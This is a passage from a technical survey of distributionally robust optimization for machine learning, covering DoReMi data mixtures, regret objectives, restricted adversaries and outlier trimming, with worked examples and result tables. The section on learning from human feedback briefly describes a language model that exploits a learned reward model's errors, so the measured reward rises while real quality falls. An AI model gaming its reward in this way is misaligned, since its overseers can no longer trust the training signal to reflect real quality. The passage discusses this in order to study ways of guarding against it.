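The first part, the entropy $H(p_z)$, is the loss of a perfect model of that topic. The second part is the excess loss, and it is zero only if the model matches the topic exactly. Subtracting the entropy changes the objective to

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_z q_z\, \mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

with the same cap on the topic weights $q_z$ as before. Ordinary training doesn't need this correction, because the entropy of the whole training distribution is a constant that the model cannot affect. In the robust version the adversary chooses among topics with different entropies, so the entropy affects its choice.

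A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that news and reviews have no sentences in common, and that the model describes each perfectly but must decide what share $w$ of its probability to give to news. The two KL divergences are $-\log w$ and $-\log(1-w)$, and the larger of them is smallest at $w = 1/2$. With raw loss, the two totals are equal when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = e^{H_{\text{news}} - H_{\text{reviews}}}.$$

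For 20-word sentences with the achievable losses in the table, the entropies are 78 and 44, so the model would favour news by a factor of $e^{34}$, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$. Real topics overlap and real models are less flexible, but the effect is in the same direction.

The true entropies are unknown. Oren and colleagues estimate them by fitting a separate bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one, to each topic. Bigram models are poor language models, so these baselines are much too high, but the comparison between topics is unaffected if every baseline is too high by the same amount. Suppose the bigram losses are 5.4 on news and 3.7 on reviews, both 1.5 above the achievable level. The language model's relative losses are then −1.4 and −0.7, and reviews are still worse by 0.7. If the bigram losses were instead 1.0 too high on news and 1.8 too high on reviews, the relative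 losses would be −0.9 and −1.0, and the adversary would put more weight on news again.

When Oren and colleagues removed the baseline but kept the topics, the model became less robust as the share of reviews in the training data fell. It concentrated almost entirely on newswire and did badly on reviews. The model failed more severely without topics, so the topics seem to matter more than the baseline, at least on this pair of sources.

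### How DoReMi chooses a training mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied the idea to pretraining, with a different aim. They use DRO to find good proportions for the training text and then discard the robust model. The method works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some default mixture of the domains.
2. Start training a second small model, the proxy, with equal domain weights. At each step, draw a batch with equal shares of every domain.
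3. For each domain, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's loss on every token (a word or part of a word), set negative differences to zero, and average the results. Call this average $\lambda_g$.
4. Update the domain weights as in the usual loop, with $\lambda_g$ as the loss and a step size of 1, and mix in a fraction 0.001 of the uniform weights.
5. Update the proxy on the weighted loss, and repeat from step 3.
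6. Average the domain weights over all training steps, and train the large model in the ordinary way on text drawn in those proportions.

Averaging the weights in step 6 makes the final mixture less extreme than the adversary's choice at any one moment. However, the clipping in step 3 can make a domain look as if it has room for improvement just because the proxy and the reference disagree erratically on it. If the two models are equally good on a domain, but their losses on each token differ by 0.5 in a random direction, the average clipped difference is 0.25 instead of zero.

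Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. On The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, the new mixture raised average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture, and the model matched the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of academic papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Perplexity improved in all 22 domains, including ArXiv.

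On a Google dataset with eight domains, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. After a second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's weights, it matched a mixture that Google had tuned on the test tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest that reweighting had a smaller effect because this dataset had fewer domains, and that finer domains could increase the gains. They add that controlling DRO's pessimism will be important with very fine domains, since DRO could put all the weight on a few worst-case examples. The two datasets differ in text and baselines, so they are weak evidence for a trend, and neither has fine-grained groups.

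An ablation supports using excess loss, the proxy's loss minus the reference's. Excess loss gave higher downstream accuracy than the proxy's loss alone, which favours the hardest domains, or the negative of the reference's loss alone, which favours the easiest.

The proxy models also show that DRO can hurt the model it trains. At one billion parameters, the proxy was worse than an ordinary model of the same size in all 22 domains. An ordinary model trained with the proxy's averaged domain weights beat the baseline in 19 of them.

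### An odd consequence of a shared reference

DoReMi takes its baseline from one reference model for all domains, whereas topic CVaR fits a separate model to each topic. If DoReMi's reference model minimises the average loss under the default weights, no model of the same kind can have a lower loss on every domain, because its average would then be lower too. The worst-case excess loss therefore can't be negative. The reference model has zero excess loss on every domain, so it already minimises the worst-case excess loss. If the losses are convex, the default weights are also an optimal choice for the adversary.

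So if both small models were trained to the optimum, DoReMi could return the mixture it started with. Its weights are informative only because the proxy is still learning. An untrained proxy has about the same loss on every domain, so its excess loss is at first largest where the reference model's loss is lowest. Later, the ranking of domains by excess loss depends on how quickly the proxy learns each one. Xie and colleagues report that most of the change in the weights happens early in training. They also report that a proxy with a billion parameters upweighted a different collection of web text than the smaller proxy did.

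### Later tests and successors

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi with uniform mixing on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. The table shows the change in average test perplexity; negative numbers are improvements.

| Text sources | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | −0.3 |
| GitHub, C4 (filtered web text) | +5.3 |
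| Books, StackExchange | −0.2 |
| ArXiv, books, StackExchange | −0.4 |
| CommonCrawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | +6.9 |
| All seven sources | +0.7 |

DoReMi is designed to reduce the worst excess loss, not the average perplexity, but on held-out text it did not meet this objective either in three of the six cases. The reference model in these experiments was the uniform mixture itself, and when DoReMi's average is higher than the reference's, at least one source must be worse than under the reference.

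The explanation in *Aioli* is that DoReMi ignores transfer between domains. If $p_h$ is the share of domain $h$ in the next stretch of training, the loss on domain $g$ changes roughly as

$$L_g^{\text{next}} = L_g - \sum_h A_{gh}\,p_h,$$

where $A_{gh}$ measures how much training on $h$ helps $g$. DoReMi's update is equivalent to assuming that $A_{gh}$ is zero unless $g = h$. In reality, training on one kind of web text helps with another. Chen, Hu and colleagues estimate these effects during training and use them to set the mixture. Their method beat uniform mixing in all six cases, though by only 0.27 points on average.

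Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, report a more favourable result. They trained billion-parameter models on 17 domains of The Pile and measured average accuracy on 13 tasks.

| Mixture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-chosen weights | 45.75% |
| General web pages only | 47.83% |
| DoReMi | 47.94% |
| RegMix | 48.22% |
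| Yuan and colleagues' method | 48.50% |

DoReMi beat the hand-chosen weights by more than two points, but training only on general web pages did almost as well. Most of the gain may therefore come from the large share of web text rather than from the use of excess loss. Yuan and colleagues give DoReMi weights of 0.61 for web pages and 0.07 for Wikipedia, the same as the published ones, so their comparison may test the original mixture more than a new run of the method. They criticise the method itself for the computation it requires and for weights that oscillate throughout training, which they attribute to noisy losses on text that the model sees only once.

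RegMix and similar methods have largely replaced DoReMi. They train many small models on different fixed mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed a version for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open language models. With 64 domains, it improved performance on downstream tasks by about 12% over using each domain in proportion to its size.

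This approach has no adversary, so it cannot be over-pessimistic, but it optimises average performance and gives no special protection to the worst domain. It also scales poorly to fine groups. Chen, Murray and colleagues find that the number of small models needed grows linearly with the number of domains. Their standard setting is three times the number of domains plus three, which is 195 models for 64 domains and about 3,000 for 1,000.

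### Regret

Excess loss is a special case of regret, which compares a decision with the best one that was available. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, replace the DRO objective with

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \Big[\, R_Q(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_Q(\theta') \Big],$$

where $R_Q(\theta)$ is the expected loss under distribution $Q$. Each distribution has its own baseline, the loss of the model that would be best for it alone.

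Their example has two groups of numbers. In the first, every number is 0.1. In the second, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict the same number for both groups, and the loss is the squared error. If the only choices are 0.3 and 0.6, the losses are as follows.

| Prediction | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
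| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the second group's loss by 0.03 but raises the first group's by 0.21 compared with 0.3, the prediction that minimises regret. If the model can predict any number, DRO gives 0.5, which depends only on the second group, because the coin flips keep that group's loss at 0.25 or more. Minimising regret still gives 0.3, halfway between the two group means.

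Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, show how to compute such a solution for convex losses. The simplest version trains a separate model for each group, measures its loss on fresh samples, and then runs group DRO on the difference between the shared model's loss and that group-specific loss. In theory this needs as many samples as plain group DRO, up to a constant factor. However, it requires training an extra model for every group, which is reasonable for ten groups but takes a great deal of computation for a thousand.

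Minimising regret usually gives up some worst-case performance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. DRO optimises worst-case profit directly, so its worst-case profit is higher, but only slightly, while the regret method achieves far lower regret. Minimising absolute loss may still be right for a hospital that must keep errors below a fixed rate everywhere, because misreading an ambiguous scan can harm the patient even if no model could have done better.

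### Regret in learning from human feedback

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a similar case against ordinary DRO when the reward is uncertain. A language model trained against a learned reward model eventually exploits the reward model's errors, so the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. Ordinary DRO would train for the worst plausible reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic, because it protects the absolute reward and ignores what the reward model has learned about which responses are better.

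For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the model gives it. The adversary may change the rewards by a total of $\delta$. Under DRO, it does the most damage by subtracting all of $\delta$ from the likeliest response, so the model maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

Under regret, the adversary instead adds $\delta$ to a response that the model gives too rarely, which makes the model's choice look worse by comparison. The model then maximises

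$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i).$$

With three responses whose learned rewards are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and $\delta = 1$, DRO gives the first two responses 50% each, while the regret solution gives them 70% and 30%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the regret solution always has at least as high a true reward as the DRO solution. This can fail if the ranking is wrong. If an error in the learned reward inflates the first response's score and its true reward is 0, DRO's expected true reward in this example is 0.30 and the regret solution's is 0.18.

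They tested the method on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. One reward model supplied the training signal, and a larger one, which agreed with it on 85.7% of comparisons, served as the judge. The table gives the highest improvement in the judge's score during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| DRO | 0.79 |
| Regret, bonus for one response | 1.17 |
| PPO (a standard algorithm) | 1.20 |
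| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |

DRO did worse than both methods that ignore uncertainty, which supports the claim that it is over-pessimistic. But the simpler regret method also did worse than both. The best regret method also spreads the correction over several responses and increases $\delta$ as the model moves away from its starting point, so regret alone does not explain its lead. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to tune the settings, and reaching the peak scores requires someone with access to the judge to stop training at the right moment. The experiment has no groups of examples, so it supports the general argument for regret more than the use of regret with fine-grained groups.

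### A reference model that neglects the same group

A poor reference model can make a neglected group look unavoidably hard. Suppose the reference model in the first example had seen few reviews and had a loss of 3.0 on them. The measured excess loss on reviews would be zero instead of 0.8, and the adversary would choose news.

The earlier data set of 1,000 examples shows why this is hard to avoid. The minority's 100 examples have a loss of 1.0, and the ten wrong labels have a loss of 5.0. A reference model trained in the ordinary way on the same data would have about the same losses, so the excess loss would be close to zero for both. This solves the wrong-label problem, even with one example per group, but it also hides the minority. If a good model could reach a loss of 0.3 on the minority, the minority's true excess loss is 0.7. Training the reference model for longer may not help. Once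 it has memorised every label, its losses are all near zero, so excess loss is almost the same as raw loss and the wrong labels are again the worst group.

The reference model therefore has to learn the minority's pattern without memorising the wrong labels. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) describes Re-Mix, a version of DoReMi for robots that keeps the reference model with the lowest validation loss. This guards against memorisation, but it does little for a small group if the validation data have the same proportions as the training data, because the small group hardly affects the average loss. Training the reference model on equal shares of each group would better protect groups that are large enough.

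Repeating DoReMi with a new reference model could help or hurt. If a domain loses weight in the first round, the second round's reference model will be weaker on it. The domain then looks harder, and its weight can fall again. On the Google dataset, news fell from 10% to 2% of the mixture between the first and second rounds, and forums fell from 16% to 4%. The mixture tuned on the test tasks gave each 2%, so these reductions were probably justified. Without such a mixture to compare against, a designer could not easily tell whether a reduction was justified or was self-reinforcing neglect.

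### Baselines for very small groups

Training a separate baseline model for each group avoids this kind of neglect, but it fails when the groups are tiny. The blurred images from earlier have labels that are coin flips, and their lowest achievable loss is 0.69. If the designer estimates this baseline by fitting a constant prediction to the group's labels, the average estimate depends on the group's size.

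| Images in the group | Average estimated baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.69 |

When a group contains only one image, the baseline model predicts the label it has seen, so its loss is zero. The excess loss then equals the raw loss, and the blurred image looks neglected. The same happens when a mislabelled image is in a group of its own. More flexible baseline models have this problem at larger group sizes too.

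Agarwal and Zhang give an example of the harm that a misleadingly low baseline can do. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two distributions, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. Most people would choose the second. Now suppose a third model is added with losses of 0 and 1, perhaps because it overfits the first distribution. The first model's regrets are then 0.50 and 0.50, and the second's are 0.51 and 0. Minimising the largest regret selects the first model, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower than the second model's on the first distribution and is 0.50 higher on the second.

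Measuring the baseline on held-out examples removes the downward bias, but a small group has few examples to hold out. In a version of their method for groups of different sizes, Zhang and colleagues prove that the excess loss of group $g$ approaches its target at a rate of about $\log m/\sqrt{n_g}$ for smooth losses. Ignoring constants, for 1,000 groups and losses between 0 and 1, this is 0.07 for a group with 10,000 samples and 0.7 for one with 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice.

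A shared reference model can cancel some of the sampling noise. If a group happens to contain difficult examples, both models' losses rise and the difference between them changes little. If the two models' losses on single examples are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9, the noise in the difference is 45% of the noise in the raw loss. For 10,000 examples in 1,000 equally hard groups, this reduces the largest chance deviation from about 1.03 to 0.46. Subtracting a reference loss estimated separately on ten other examples per group would instead raise it to about 1.46.

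A reasonable compromise is to train a baseline model on each cluster of a few hundred examples or more, then compare its loss with the main model's on every small group within that cluster. This baseline model is less able to memorise a group of ten, and comparing the two models on the same examples still cancels some noise. But if the cluster mixes blurred and clear images, the baseline model must recognise the blurred ones and be less confident about them. If it predicts all the images with the same confidence, the baseline will be wrong for both kinds.

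## Keeping the adversary from singling out arbitrary examples

A designer without trustworthy groups has to let the adversary weight examples one at a time. A wrong label is then no longer averaged with correct ones, and a single example is too little data for a useful baseline. One of the two main remedies is a simple adversary, which can choose only sets of examples that share some simple feature, such as a background. The other is trimming, which discards the examples with the highest losses before the adversary chooses its weights.

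A simple adversary works only if real groups are easy to describe and errors are hard to describe, and trimming works only if errors have higher losses than every group that matters.

### Groups that a simple rule can describe

In Waterbirds, one feature and one label describe the 56 waterbirds on land, but no rule that simple describes 56 wrong labels scattered at random. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) therefore limits the adversary by the amount of information needed to specify its choice. Choosing one rule from a list of 1,000 simple ones takes about 10 bits, while choosing an arbitrary set of ten examples out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, because there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ such sets.

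To apply the limit, the designer first fixes a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over weighting functions that does not depend on the data. The adversary picks another distribution $\delta$ over the same functions and gives each example its average weight under $\delta$. The allowed weightings are

$$\mathcal{W}(\gamma) = \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\delta}[w] \;:\; \mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\|\,\pi) \le \gamma \,\big\}.$$

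This KL divergence differs from the one in the weight penalty, which measures how unequal the weights are. The weights are equally unequal whether the adversary puts them all on a random half of the images or on the half with the darkest backgrounds, but only the random half needs a long description.

In the simplest case, the weight depends on a linear function of the features with parameters $\theta_w$, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. If $\delta$ is a Gaussian centred on $\theta_w$ with the same spread, the divergence is proportional to $\|\theta_w\|^2$. Limiting the information is then the same as limiting the size of the adversary's parameters.

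During training, the adversary is a small model that takes the features from the learner's last layer and the recorded label, and outputs a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)\,w_i - \text{penalty},$$

so it gains by giving weight to examples whose loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$. The learner then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, and the two alternate.

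The method, BR-DRO, has two versions. In the first, the adversary is a linear layer with an $\ell_2$ penalty, $\|\theta_w\|^2$, and in the second it is a small network with an information bottleneck. The network maps an example's features to a Gaussian distribution, draws a random code from it and computes the example's weight from the code alone. The penalty is the KL divergence between that distribution and a standard Gaussian. It can be zero if the code ignores the example, and it rises with the amount of detail the code carries about the example.

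The penalty matters even for the linear version. The network used on Waterbirds produces 2,048 features per image, but there are only about 1,100 training images of waterbirds. Because there are more features than images, an unpenalised linear layer could single out almost any subset of those images. In the experiments, BR-DRO with a weak penalty performed about as well as CVaR, and worst-group accuracy improved only when the penalty was strong.

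### Results with a simple adversary

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a heavily regularised model with ERM, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. Class reweighting only balances the classes. Group DRO is the only method here that uses group labels for the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
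|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Class reweighting | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| JTT | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| BR-DRO, linear | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

BR-DRO improved on CVaR by 9 to 16 points, which is good evidence that limiting the adversary helps. But the abstract's claim that BR-DRO matches group DRO holds only on CivilComments. Class reweighting, which has no adversary, came within about a point of BR-DRO on all three data sets, so the case for BR-DRO on clean data is modest.

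BR-DRO's advantage appears when labels are wrong. After the researchers flipped random labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, it had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and CVaR. They showed why with a synthetic data set in which each input had a feature that determined the label, a misleading feature that usually agreed with it, and many noise features that allowed a model to memorise examples. JTT put most of its extra weight on mislabelled points, which the model then memorised. When the adversary could use only a few features, it put its extra weight on the true minority instead, and the model learned the right feature.

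The researchers also checked which examples the adversary selected in Waterbirds and CelebA, counting the 10% with the highest weights as its selection. BR-DRO's selection consistently contained a larger share of minority examples than CVaR's, and by the end of training a larger share than JTT's. It included about the same fraction of all minority examples as JTT's. On Waterbirds, even a perfect adversary's selection would have been at most about half minority examples, because the two minority groups make up only about 5% of the dataset.

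A separate test on CivilComments evaluated the methods on finer groups. The usual 16 groups combine one of eight demographic identities with a label, and adding every pair of identities gives 72 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell for every method, to 63.0% for group DRO, 62.9% for BR-DRO with the bottleneck and 56.5% for CVaR. Finer groups alone would explain some of the drop. BR-DRO still kept its lead over CVaR on groups defined by two identities.

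These results also relied on validation data with group labels. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy alone, BR-DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 69% on Waterbirds and 52% to 56% on CelebA. JTT and CVaR, tuned the same way, did even worse.

The theory only partly supports restricting the adversary. The error in estimating the worst-case loss from $n$ examples grows roughly as $\sqrt{\gamma/n}$, plus a term for the complexity of the model, so the worst-case loss is easier to estimate when the adversary is simpler. For one version of the algorithm, the bound on pessimism is proportional to $1 - n^{-\gamma}$. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 1$, the bound is at 99.9% of its maximum, so it is of little use for realistic adversaries.

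The argument that no simple rule can pick out wrong labels also has a gap, because the adversary sees the recorded label together with the learner's features, which training has shaped to separate the classes. Among images recorded as waterbirds, the simple rule "looks like a landbird" picks out mislabelled landbirds. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that an adversary able to separate the wrong labels would probably make the model memorise them. The penalty seems to have prevented most of this in the tests, but better features could lower the penalty on such a rule.

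### Moving weight only between neighbours

Another way to restrict the adversary is to use the positions of the examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) connects each training example to its $k$ nearest neighbours and lets weight flow only along these connections, from examples with lower loss to those with higher loss. The number of steps limits how far weight can travel, and a small extra term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

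Suppose a mislabelled example has five neighbours, all with the same low loss as the examples around them. Without the extra term, the adversary can move weight to the mislabelled example only from those five, so it ends with at most six times its ordinary weight. Under an f-divergence, the adversary could move weight to it from every example in the data set.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a regression problem with 10,000 points, 5% of them from a minority in which a misleading feature's correlation with the target was reversed. They then added errors to the targets of 20 points. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the minority.

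| Method | Clean targets | 20 wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.876 | 0.845 |
| KL-ball DRO | 0.713 | 0.879 |
| Neighbour-based DRO | 0.492 | 0.537 |

Errors in 0.2% of the data eliminated the benefit of ordinary DRO, while the neighbour-based method kept most of its advantage. However, the neighbour-based method had a higher error on the majority than ERM (0.542 against 0.335 with the wrong targets).

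The method worked well with $k = 5$ and $k = 20$, but at $k = 100$ the graph began to merge the two populations and the minority error rose to 0.673. If every example is a neighbour of every other, the method becomes DRO with a KL divergence. Too few connections can also be a problem, because weight moves only along the graph's edges. A minority with no connection to the rest of the data could never gain any total weight, however high its loss.

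### Trimming the highest losses

DORO, which Zhai and colleagues developed in response to their experiments on COMPAS, leaves the adversary free to choose any examples but first removes the most suspicious ones. For each batch of $n$ examples, it takes the following steps:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Drop the highest $\lfloor \varepsilon n \rfloor$, where $\varepsilon$ is the designer's estimate of the fraction of outliers.
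3. Apply the DRO objective to the rest. For CVaR, $\alpha$ is then a fraction of the examples that remain.
4. Take a gradient step on that objective.

The algorithm drops examples for only one epoch at a time, so a dropped example can return in the next epoch if its loss has fallen relative to the others.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, relate this to CVaR through the set of distributions that remain after deleting a fraction of the data. An adversary choosing from this set deletes the lowest losses, which gives CVaR. DORO deletes the highest losses before letting the adversary act. Their own method guards against a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outliers in future data, where the worst-case loss is

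$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{average loss} + \varepsilon\times\text{maximum loss}.$$

The maximum can be infinite, so it is taken only over a region that contains most of the data. Without a restriction like this, the objective would be extremely over-pessimistic.

The table shows how sensitive trimming is to $\varepsilon$ on the data set of 1,000 examples. For simplicity, it uses the whole data set as one batch and CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$.

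| Fraction trimmed | Wrong labels left | Minority examples left | Minority's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 5% | 0 | 60 | 63% |
| 11% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Trimming 1% removes all the mislabelled examples and no others, but trimming 5% also removes 40 of the 100 minority examples. All minority examples in this data set have the same loss, so the choice of those 40 is arbitrary and the model could still learn the minority's pattern from the other 60. In real data, trimming would remove the hardest minority examples. The model would then not train on them, so their losses would stay high and they would probably be trimmed again.

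Small batches make trimming less precise. In a random batch of 100 from this data set, trimming 1% always removes one example. About 35% of batches contain no wrong label, so the algorithm removes a correctly labelled example instead. About 26% contain two or more, so at least one wrong label remains. If the batch has fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ examples, the algorithm removes nothing.

### What DORO guarantees

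Zhai and colleagues assume that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from the clean one. They prove that the CVaR of DORO's solution on clean data is close to the lowest achievable. If the losses have a bounded second moment, the gap is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the worst case, no method that sees only the contaminated data can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

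A second result covers the worst group directly. If the smallest group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean data, the worst group's loss is at most the larger of

$$3 \times \text{the CVaR objective after trimming} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With $\sigma = 1$, 1% outliers and a group that makes up 10% of the data, the second quantity is about 3. For a group that makes up 1%, it is about 30. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare groups that DRO is supposed to protect.

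### DORO on photographs and comments

On CelebA, trimming raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% and its average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 68.0%. Trimming helped chi-square DRO less, raising worst-group accuracy from 67.8% to 68.3% on CelebA and from 65.6% to 67.2% on CivilComments. Both of these gains are within the margins of error. Chi-square DRO's average accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, although Zhai and colleagues describe the improvement from trimming as consistent.

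Trimming also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO. Worst-group accuracy still varied a lot, with standard deviations of 17 and 13 points, so choosing when to stop training remained important.

When Zhai and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at 0.5% and fell when they trimmed more. They suggest that about 0.5% of the data may be outliers. However, the smallest of the 16 groups in this experiment makes up about 0.8% of the data. Trimming 1% could in principle remove the whole group, so the drop in accuracy could also come from losing minority examples. Both explanations could be true, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between them.

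### Outliers that are far away

Wasserstein DRO, in which the adversary may also move the examples, has its own problem with outliers. The designer chooses a radius large enough for the ball around the training data to contain the true distribution. If 1% of the examples lie 100 units from where they should be, they add one unit to the average distance. The designer must then enlarge the radius for all the data, so the ball includes many implausible distributions.

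Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore leave out the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data that costs most to move before they measure the distance. They also require the adversary's distribution to have limited variance around a robust estimate of the mean. For a loss whose slope is at most $L$, the resulting decision's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

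$$L\big(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the radius and $d$ the number of dimensions. No method can improve on this rate in general. If the best model depends on only $k$ combinations of the inputs, $k$ replaces $d$. With 100 dimensions and 1% outliers, the square root is 1, but with a single relevant combination it is 0.1.

Unlike DORO, which treats a high loss as the sign of an outlier, this method scores each example by its loss minus a penalty for distance from the estimated centre. It then ignores the examples with the lowest scores, so a distant outlier can be ignored even if its loss is high. The designer must know roughly how large the ordinary shifts are, and either the fraction of outliers or the spread of the clean data. Nietert and colleagues prove that some knowledge of this kind is necessary to match the bound.

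Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replace the hard cut with a gradual one. When changes to the examples are expensive, their method weights each example roughly in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{loss} - h}{\lambda\beta}\right),$$

where $h$ grows with distance from the estimated centre, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are settings. They compared the methods on a classification task with 100 examples and ten features, in which 10% of the inputs were corrupted. When the corruption was mild, accuracy was 73% with standard DRO, 72% with the hard cut and 92% with the gradual one. When it moved the outliers much further away, the figures were 56%, 97% and 95%. The gradual version was also far faster. In a regression test with 10,000 examples, it took 12 seconds instead of 24 minutes and was equally accurate.

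Both methods handle unusual inputs better than wrong labels. A mislabelled photograph of a bird looks like any other photograph of a bird, so its distance from the centre is typical. The hard cut would probably keep it, and the exponential would increase its weight because its loss is high.

### Robust statistics for a few large groups

The same ideas can protect group weights from noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate three specialised teachers. The loss for each domain measured how far the model's predictions were from those of that domain's teacher. This was the experiment in which the code domain kept its extra weight long after a brief burst in its loss. The worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps. Excluding the burst, the gap between the two worst domains was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise on more than half of the steps.

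Their November 2026 method makes three changes to the usual loop. It starts from an allocation based on how fast each domain is improving, and moves that allocation towards equal shares when the leading domain's score is not clearly above the noise. It also keeps each new loss within a fixed ratio of the median of recent losses, so a single spike has a limited and temporary effect, while a lasting change gets through after a short delay.

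The third change redefines the worst case. If $\ell_d$ is the smoothed loss of domain $d$ and $\ell_d^*$ is the lowest value it has reached, the adversary acts on

$$h_d = \min\!\left(\log\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^*},\; \log\kappa\right), \qquad q_d \propto p_d\,e^{\eta h_d},$$

where $p_d$ is the starting allocation and $\kappa$ caps the measured regression. The formula leaves out a floor that keeps every domain in training. Like excess loss, this avoids favouring a domain just because it is hard, but it needs no reference model. Its weakness is that a domain that the model never learned has not regressed, so this step gives it no extra protection.

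Chen and colleagues replayed a recorded training run and inserted a one-step spike of 64 times the normal loss. Clipping reduced the largest shift in the shares from 0.172 to 0.033, and the shift remaining after 40 steps from 0.027 to 0.002.

The full method scored highest on five of six benchmarks in mathematics, code and instruction following. It averaged 32.9% over the six, against 31.9% for standard group DRO. Removing the noise adjustment lowered the average to 32.3%, and removing the clipping lowered it to 32.6%. Removing the worst-case step left it at 32.9%, because a gain on one instruction-following test offset small losses elsewhere. Each reduced version was run only once, but the noise adjustment and clipping seem to have contributed more than the worst-case step. The experiment had only three domains, so it does not show how the method would handle thousands of tiny groups.

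Persistent errors are harder to filter than spikes. In another test, Chen and colleagues corrupted the code teacher's signal from step 30 onwards, which raised the measured loss to about 2.5 times its normal level. The method kept giving code about a third of the training, almost the same as without corruption, while a competing method cut the share to 18%. The steadier allocation left the model closer to its teachers in both code and mathematics. But if the teacher's answers had been useless rather than noisy, a third of the training would have been wasted.

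### A rare group can look exactly like noise

Suppose two data sets produce the same list of losses, with ten examples at 5.0 and the rest much lower. In one data set those ten are mislabelled, and in the other they are the only patients with a rare disease. A rule that uses only the losses must treat the ten examples the same way in both, so it either trains on the errors or neglects the patients, whatever the values of $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ or the penalty.

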